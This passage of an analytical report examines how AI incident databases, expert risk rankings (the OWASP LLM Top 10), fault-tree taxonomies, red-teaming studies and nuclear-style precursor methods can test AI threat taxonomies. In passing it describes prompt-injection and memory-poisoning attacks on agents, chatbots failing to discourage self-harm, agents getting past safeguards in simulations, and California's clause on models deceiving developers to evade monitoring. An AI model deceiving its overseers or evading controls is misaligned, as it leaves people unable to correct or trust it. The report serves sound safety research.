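A rating of "strong" is also a prediction. The ratings are based on criteria that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses to judge how likely a recommendation is to work. Nobody followed the 300 cases to see which changes hospitals made or whether fewer patients were harmed.

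A convincing test would compare hospitals or squadrons that acted on their category counts with similar ones that didn't, and it would have to run for a long time. If a squadron averages ten accidents of a certain kind a year, it will have seven or fewer in about 22 percent of years by luck alone. A commander who introduced a new training course and then saw seven such accidents in a year would have very little reason to credit the course.

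### Why a rising count of AI incidents says little about danger

Three quantities determine how many AI incidents a database records:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that gets recorded

The number of incidents in a database rises with the amount of AI use, the risk of each use, and the share of incidents that gets recorded. AI use has grown enormously, so the count could rise steeply even if each use had become safer. The share recorded also changes with press coverage.

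Mengesha and colleagues designed their monitoring framework to separate these quantities. An analyst starts with a narrowly worded question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates the total harm and the amount of exposure for two periods, and divides one by the other to get harm per use. The two trends together put the problem in one of four groups:

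| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Use rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Use falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

If there is an authoritative count, such as official crash filings, the analyst uses it. Otherwise, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a range. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate and calls the question "unclassifiable". This rule is sensible because, without it, very few reports of a harm in a database could be mistaken for evidence that the harm is rare.

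### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main example concerns conversations in which American users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It asks in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. No complete count exists, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it in three steps:

1. From the number of ChatGPT users, the American share of them and ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic, they estimated that 34 million people in the United States used chatbots each week in January 2024, and 243 million in December 2025.
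2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this figure to all chatbots for the whole two years.
3. From OpenAI's tests of its models, they estimated that 60 percent of responses in such conversations were bad until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

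The results look very different from the raw incident counts:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD monitor after removing duplicates and general reports | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
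| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Someone who saw only the OECD entries would think that chatbots had become far more dangerous. On these estimates, the risk in each conversation fell by about 44 percent, while the number of bad conversations rose because many more people were using chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classify the problem as "mitigating". (They print the calculation of the fall as 3/1.7, which is upside down, but their answer of about 0.55 is right.)

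The equation above also lets us estimate how much reporting changed. The AIID's matches rose sixfold while the estimated number of bad conversations rose by a factor of 1.7, so the chance that a bad conversation led to an AIID entry rose by a factor of about 3.6. This figure is rough because some of those entries describe safety tests or large groups of users, but it shows that an incident count can rise much faster than the harm it is supposed to track.

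### How far to trust the estimate

The framework is meant to compare separate estimates of harm and use, but in this example the harm estimate depends on the use estimate. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses, so dividing harm by conversations gives back that share. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore OpenAI's finding about its own models, averaged over the year.

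OpenAI's tests also used conversations chosen because they were difficult. Its models may do better in ordinary ones, in which case 60 percent is too high. They may also do worse in very long conversations, where safeguards can weaken. Other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same time. ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80 to 60 percent over the two years, so the assumption that all chatbots behave like ChatGPT matters more in 2025 than in 2024.

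Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge much of this and rate their confidence as "medium". They also ran a simulation in which each estimate could be wrong by a plausible amount. The result was "mitigating" in 58.6 percent of runs, "unclassifiable" in 31.6 percent and "escalating" in 9.8 percent. These percentages are less precise than they look, because the researchers chose the size of the errors by rough judgement. The simulation also varied harm and use independently, although one had been calculated from the other.

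By the same method, American users had about 31,000 bad conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.0015 × 0.6) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.0015 × 0.08). If the inputs are right, the weekly number rose steeply until the summer of 2025 and then fell back to about where it had started, despite a sevenfold increase in users. The framework shows this as a rise in harm because it compares only whole years. Mengesha and colleagues mention this limitation in general terms, but the monthly figures they had already calculated would have revealed the fall.

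An average can also hide a group for whom things are getting worse. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, and many teenagers use "companion" chatbots, which play a character and tend to agree with the user. Character.AI, the largest of these services, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. It still has far fewer users than ChatGPT, so even a sharp deterioration there would barely change the total. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers and companion chatbots separately, and a regulator should probably do so before relying on the "mitigating" label.

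The estimate, which covers conversations in which a chatbot failed to discourage self-harm, also doesn't show how many people then hurt themselves. Measuring that would take health data or surveys of users.

### Where nobody can count the uses

Deliberate attacks are even harder to classify. Mengesha and colleagues also tried the framework on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and could classify neither, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and victims rarely report failed attempts. They could classify fraud with cloned voices only by using the number of people who might be targeted in place of the number who were. If criminals made ten times as many calls to the same population, this measure of exposure wouldn't change, and the extra fraud would look like an increase in harm per use.

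Data on near misses could help, as it does in aviation, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting it for AI. There is also no agreement on whether a failure that recurs in thousands of conversations is one incident or thousands. Companies already have some of this data because their automated filters flag suspicious exchanges, but the filters miss a good deal. In one study of cloud services for generative AI that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38 percent of the incidents.

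For some systems, records already show how often they are used. Baltimore County's schools can count all Omnilert alerts, cancellations and calls to the police. Students are handcuffed too rarely to show whether the inspector general's recommendations work, but the county could track how often somebody passes on an alert after the safety staff have cancelled it. This rate, per thousand alerts, might fall after the county trained staff and sent alerts to fewer people. If it also stayed the same in similar districts that made no changes, the county would have some evidence that acting on the causes had made students safer.

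## Testing threat taxonomies when incidents are few

Some AI incidents, such as false gun alerts in schools, happen often enough to count. But a threat taxonomy may also need categories for incidents with no known cases, such as an AI system helping someone release a biological weapon.

The incident record can't refute a category that has no incidents in it. If a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, there is about a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without one. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, that figure is 99 percent, so a decade without the disaster does very little to distinguish the two rates. It also doesn't confirm that the category belongs in the taxonomy, since the record would look the same if the disaster were impossible. A record with no incidents is evidence only against a claim that the disaster is common.

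### Checking an expert ranking against incidents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, ranks the ten most important security risks in software built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, working group members Kyriakos Lambros and Steve Wilson compared the experts' ranking with a record of real incidents. They did this before OWASP released its latest list in August 2026.

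About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks for importance. Ten were already on the list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that the group had merged into broader ones. For the comparison, Lambros and Wilson used 6,639 labelled incidents, of which 6,297 came from three public databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC. Three language models classified each incident by voting on which of the 20 risks it fitted, if any.

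They then checked the labels for precision, the share of incidents filed under an entry that belong there. Precision was 93 percent for prompt injection (instructions that divert a model from its task) but 13 percent for "vector and embedding weaknesses", a narrow entry about how some AI systems store and look up information. It was also below 50 percent for three other entries, though one of those estimates came from a single checked incident.

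Raw counts would therefore be misleading. A simple correction also uses recall, which is the share of an entry's true incidents that the classifier found:

estimated true count = labelled count × precision / recall

If the models file 100 incidents under an entry with a precision of 13 percent and a recall of 50 percent, the estimate is 26. Lambros and Wilson used a fuller statistical version, which gives each entry a range of plausible ranks. (They write in one place that low precision pushes an estimate up. It pushes it down, and only low recall pushes it up.)

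The correction relies on guesses for the AIAAIC incidents. All 323 hand checks of precision used the vulnerability databases, so the model initially assumed a precision of 50 percent for AIAAIC. For 16 of the 20 entries, it also initially assumed that the classifier had found only about 1 percent of the true AIAAIC incidents. Under the simple formula, each labelled incident would then count as about 50.

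The experts' ranking and the incident ranking agreed only weakly. Weighted kappa, used here to compare two rankings instead of two coders, was 0.20, with a 90 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, which includes both chance-level and moderate agreement. The comparison covers only 17 entries because the other three could not be measured from the data: data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption of computing resources. Nearly all the incidents for those three came from one kind of source, so they could not be checked against other kinds.

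These five entries differed most:

| Entry | Experts' rank | Incident rank (90% interval) | Lambros and Wilson's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4–18) | Defences stop most attempts |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 (6–20) | The threat is too new |
| Exploitation of tool interfaces | 7 | 16 (6–20) | The threat is too new |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) | The entry overlaps with others, and many cases involve no weakness in a language model |
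| Weaponised abuse | 17 | 8 (3–15) | The definition is very broad |

Each explanation is plausible, but together they could explain away almost any result. A risk with few incidents can be called new or well defended, and one with many can be called too broadly defined. Lambros and Wilson fixed their statistical model before seeing the results, which is good practice. To test the experts, they would also have had to say in advance which incident counts would make them move a risk up or down.

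### How far to trust the OWASP comparison

Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking "robust" because four other language models did not reorder the list, but that test was about the incident ranking. They checked whether any of the four classified incidents better than the original classifier, and none did. The original classifier's balanced accuracy (recall averaged across the categories) was 0.863, compared with 0.69 to 0.74 for the others. Switching to one of those models would therefore probably not change the incident ranking much, but this is no evidence that the experts are right. The test was also fairly easy to pass, because three of the four models appear to be the same ones that originally voted on the incidents, and all four date from 2024 or 2025.

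The answer key is another weakness. One of the two authors labelled all 1,200 incidents, first without seeing the models' votes and then again after seeing them. The first labels differed from the models' consensus in 75 percent of cases, and the final labels in 553 cases, or 46 percent. If the 75 percent covers all 1,200 incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' answer at least 347 times. Some of those switches surely corrected real mistakes, but an answer key revised this far towards the models' answers will make them look more accurate than an independent one would.

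The descriptions of the classifier also conflict. According to one passage, the three models put 2,394 incidents outside all 20 entries. According to another, the classifier assigns every incident to an entry, including the roughly 38 percent of incidents in the answer key that fit none of them.

In a small outside check, the classification reproduced only 26 percent of the labels that another OWASP team had given to 46 incidents it had collected involving AI agents. A safety team would not want to rely on labels that another team would mostly reject, although Lambros and Wilson describe the result as modest corroboration.

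They disclose most of these problems, including their reliance on a single reviewer, and have published the reviewer's first and final labels. Another researcher could relabel the same incidents and measure agreement with those labels.

### Whether experts should count for 75 percent

Lambros and Wilson's blended ranking weights the vote at 75 percent and the incidents at 25 percent. The vote alone determines the positions of the three entries that the data couldn't measure.

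They argue that the list is meant to express what practitioners think, so the vote should count most. The incident data miss some risks much more than others and contain only what reaches public databases. A list meant to warn people also has to include new threats before they cause many incidents. They say that with a 25 percent weight, the data can still move a risk when the gap is large, but one flawed set of incidents can't overturn the consensus.

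These are good reasons to give the experts more weight, but they don't justify 75 percent in particular. Averaging the ranks is cruder than their method, which combines scores, but it shows how much the weighting matters. At 75/25, prompt injection has an average rank of 3.75 and misinformation 10.25. At 50/50, the averages are 6.5 and 7.5. Under their actual method, misinformation reached the top five in fewer than one in twenty simulated rankings, although it ranked second by incidents.

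A fixed weight also doesn't account for how well the data measure each entry. The incident data rank "sensitive information disclosure" between about first and sixth, but other entries anywhere from sixth to twentieth. It would make sense to give the data more weight in the first case. Lambros and Wilson also mention that the vote may be biased by what practitioners read recently and by last year's list.

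The two rankings also measure different things. The practitioners scored importance, which presumably includes how bad an attack would be, while the incident counts reflect only how often something happened. A rare but disastrous risk should rank high on importance and low on frequency. Publishing both rankings would be more informative than blending them, and a company could then decide whether it cared more about frequent problems or severe ones.

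### Deriving categories from a tree

An author can start with the outcome to avoid and logically divide the ways it could happen, rather than collect threats and hope that the list is complete. Engineers do this in fault tree analysis. The tree starts with a failure, and each branch below it tests a condition. If the branches at every point cover all the possibilities, so do the endpoints.

Critch and Russell (2023) applied this to societal-scale harm from AI in *TASRA*. Their tree has five questions. A "no" ends the process, and a "yes" leads to the next question.

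| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
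| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation (if yes, type 6: state weaponisation) |

We can show that a taxonomy has a place for every harm in its scope without observing any incidents, but Critch and Russell point out that such coverage is easy to achieve. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover everything, and we would learn nothing from it. In their view, a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful responses.

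Critch and Russell's tree reveals a gap in an earlier taxonomy, which assumed that each AI system had creators with a single intention and had no place for harm from many systems interacting. Such harm occurred in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from several companies briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market. Critch and Russell use invented stories to explore worse versions. In one, automated companies come to trade mainly with each other and gradually use up resources that people need.

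Critch and Russell also describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types don't cover everything, so it is partly an "other" category with a more informative name. If most future harms fell under Type 1, the tree would still be complete but would need more branches.

The questions are also all about the creators. Anyone applying them literally would classify a wave of fraud committed with an ordinary commercial chatbot by what the chatbot's developer expected, regardless of what the fraudsters intended. That classification might suit a regulator of developers, but it would be of little use to the police.

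### Coding invented scenarios

Logic can't show whether two people would follow the tree to the same endpoint. In Critch and Russell's first story, scientists release a free program that predicts facts about people. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested, some of those applicants turn to theft because they can't find work, and the predictions come true. Critch and Russell classify the story as type 1, but a coder could reasonably regard the scientists as a unified group that created the technology and classify it as type 2 or 3.

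Researchers could find out how often this happens by running a trial like Ergai's, in which coders classify short invented scenarios without seeing each one's intended category. For a threat that has caused no incidents, this may be the only way to test its category.

Pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact would be particularly useful. For example, a company might release a model after its own tests revealed a serious danger in one version, and after the tests found nothing in the other. Coders using Critch and Russell's tree should put the two in different categories. If they don't, they are probably overlooking the question about expected risk or reading it differently.

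People who did not develop the taxonomy should write the test scenarios, because its developers will tend to think of clear examples. Some scenarios should fit no category, and some should leave out a fact that the coder needs. Otherwise the scenarios will be easier to code than real reports, and coders will probably agree more often than they would on real reports.

Even a good result would not show whether the events could happen, how likely they are, or what the scenarios omit. La Malfa and colleagues' imagined scenarios, for example, omitted geopolitical and security risks.

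### What red-teaming adds

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It can show that a threat is possible before it has harmed anyone.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) separates the threats that researchers have documented from those they have demonstrated. It compiles 32 families of threats from 66 studies of AI agents, then selects 22 studies that carried out an attack on an agent and released some of their materials, such as code or test data, for others to inspect.

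Of the 22, sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Most of the evidence concerned manipulated prompts, memory and tools. Less of it concerned failures of human oversight, problems that spread through a whole system, and attacks whose effects last from one session to the next.

Baek and colleagues warn that these gaps apply only to the studies they selected. They excluded any study that released no materials, so someone may well have demonstrated a threat that looks untested here. Researchers may also avoid threats that are slow or expensive to test. A lack of demonstrations is therefore a reason to test the threat rather than delete its category.

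Demonstrating an attack can help when expert rankings and incident counts conflict. OWASP's experts ranked persistent memory poisoning fourth, but the incident record contained almost no cases. Several of the 22 studies demonstrated such attacks on test systems, so the experts were right that the threat exists, but the tests don't show whether it should rank fourth.

How much a demonstration proves depends on what the researchers counted as success. Baek and colleagues found that "attack success rate" could refer to a model writing forbidden text, an agent choosing a malicious tool, or a change to an outside system. They recommend reporting separately whether an attack changed the model's response, the agent's behaviour, or something outside the agent. Only changes outside the agent are close to what an incident database would record.

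Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence, so many of the attacks might fail against a well-protected system. Results also vary with the set-up. Chains of agents were especially vulnerable in one study but among the safer arrangements in another, which used a different attack and measured a different kind of harm. A threat taxonomy could list, beside each category, what researchers have demonstrated and under what conditions.

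### How nuclear regulators use near misses

Nuclear engineers have had the same shortage of data for decades because reactor cores are very rarely damaged. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore studies "precursors", lesser events that could have led to core damage.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the method. Nuclear plants have to report certain events and equipment failures. Analysts screen out the minor ones and analyze the rest with a model of the plant's safety systems and the chance that each will fail. For an event such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. If a safety system was only out of order for a while, they calculate the extra risk of core damage over that period. An event normally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million.

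In July 2024, one of the South Texas reactors lost its outside power. The reactor shut down automatically and its emergency generators started. Analysts estimated a 4 in a million chance that such an event would end in core damage, which was high enough for it to count as a precursor.

A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored higher, at 6 in a million, but did not count as a precursor. The threshold can be higher than one in a million for events that disrupt a running reactor, and at Waterford it was 18 in a million. The number of precursors therefore depends partly on where the NRC sets the thresholds.

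According to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and analysts screened out 141 of them. They identified ten precursors, including one with no event report. Over ten years there were 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. A chart that only counted precursors by category would not show this difference.

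Even with good data, trends are hard to detect. Hunter tested nine groups of precursors and found a significant trend in one, a decrease at boiling-water reactors. If nothing had changed, nine independent tests would produce at least one significant trend about 37 percent of the time. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in three years, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history, but the test found no significant trend over the decade. With only about seven precursors a year, a real increase could easily go unnoticed, although Hunter takes the lack of rising trends as a sign that plants are managing risk effectively.

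AI companies would find it hard to copy the calculation, because it requires a detailed model of how failures combine to cause an accident. Engineers have such a model for each US reactor, and the NRC uses what it learns from precursors to improve these models. No comparable model seems to exist for a catastrophe involving AI. An incident database could still record which safeguards failed and which held.

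### Comparing predictions with a simulator

The NRC also supported a test of whether analysts could predict human error. In human reliability analysis (HRA), analysts estimate how likely a control-room crew is to fail at a task and what would cause the failure. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* compared the predictions of 13 teams of analysts with the performance of 14 real crews in a simulator at Halden, Norway.

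The crews didn't know what would happen in the simulator. The Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the group assessing the predictions finished its review before seeing how the crews had done.

Each crew faced two kinds of emergency, in an easier and a harder version. One task was to identify and isolate a leaking steam generator. All 14 crews completed it in the easier version. In the harder one, the radiation readings that normally help crews find the leak had failed, and seven crews did not complete the task as defined.

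The predictions varied widely between methods, even though every team had the same detailed description of each task. Several analyses gave low chances of failure for the hardest tasks, and many ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. Some teams correctly identified what would make a task hard but didn't adjust their estimates to reflect it. Analysts with good categories can still predict badly if they have no sound way to turn those categories into probabilities.

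The analysts were sometimes too pessimistic as well. When crews started an emergency cooling procedure too late to meet the first deadline, most teams of analysts thought they were more likely to fail at the next stage too, but all of those crews started it before the core would have been damaged. No method was consistently too cautious or too optimistic, although regulators often assume that certain methods err on the safe side.

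With 14 crews, the study could test predictions about difficult tasks much better than predictions about easy ones. If no crew fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 19 percent. If seven fail, the true rate could be anywhere from 23 to 77 percent, but even that wide range rules out a prediction of one in a thousand. The NRC did not test whether different teams using the same method would make the same predictions, so some of the variation in predictions may have come from the teams rather than the methods.

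Researchers could test an AI threat taxonomy in a similar way. Analysts would use its categories to predict which safeguards an AI agent would get past in a simulated workplace, and submit their predictions before the red team began. The researchers could then find out which categories had helped predict failures. But as at Halden, they would learn only what happens once a dangerous situation arises, not how often such situations arise.

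### What the law may add

The reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, could bring in incidents that journalists never hear about. Sidhu and colleagues set out the two definitions:

| | EU AI Act: "serious incident" | SB 53: "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models |
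| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its internal parameters), or by loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
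| Near misses | Not included | Deception only |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The European definition covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the listed harms. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, draft guidance gives misclassification and a significant drop in accuracy as examples of malfunctions. These are reportable only if they lead to a listed harm, so a false gun alert that staff cancelled in time would not count. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, so two companies could report different events.

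California requires developers to report only one kind of near miss, in which a model uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring and this clearly increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The clause on model weights covers a theft only if someone dies or is injured. The threshold for catastrophic risk is also high, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage according to a California Assembly analysis.

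The European rules for high-risk systems have been delayed. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* report that obligations for uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices on 2 August 2028. Neither firm mentions the incident-reporting article separately, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before these obligations start. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026, but no final version appears to have come out by early December.

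The Act's separate duty to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models is already in force. Mayer Brown notes that the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

California's system is running. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports, but doesn't give the number received. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state to publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027.

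That summary may be of limited use for testing taxonomies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers can't simply request and code them. The reporting system only has to collect the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Coders would often need more than that to identify a cause. Even if developers reported every incident and the first summary listed none for a full year, the true rate could still be as high as about three a year.

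Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The state will therefore have developers' expectations on file before any incidents happen. Its officials could compare those expectations with the reported incidents, as the Halden study did, and publish how often the developer had foreseen that kind of incident.
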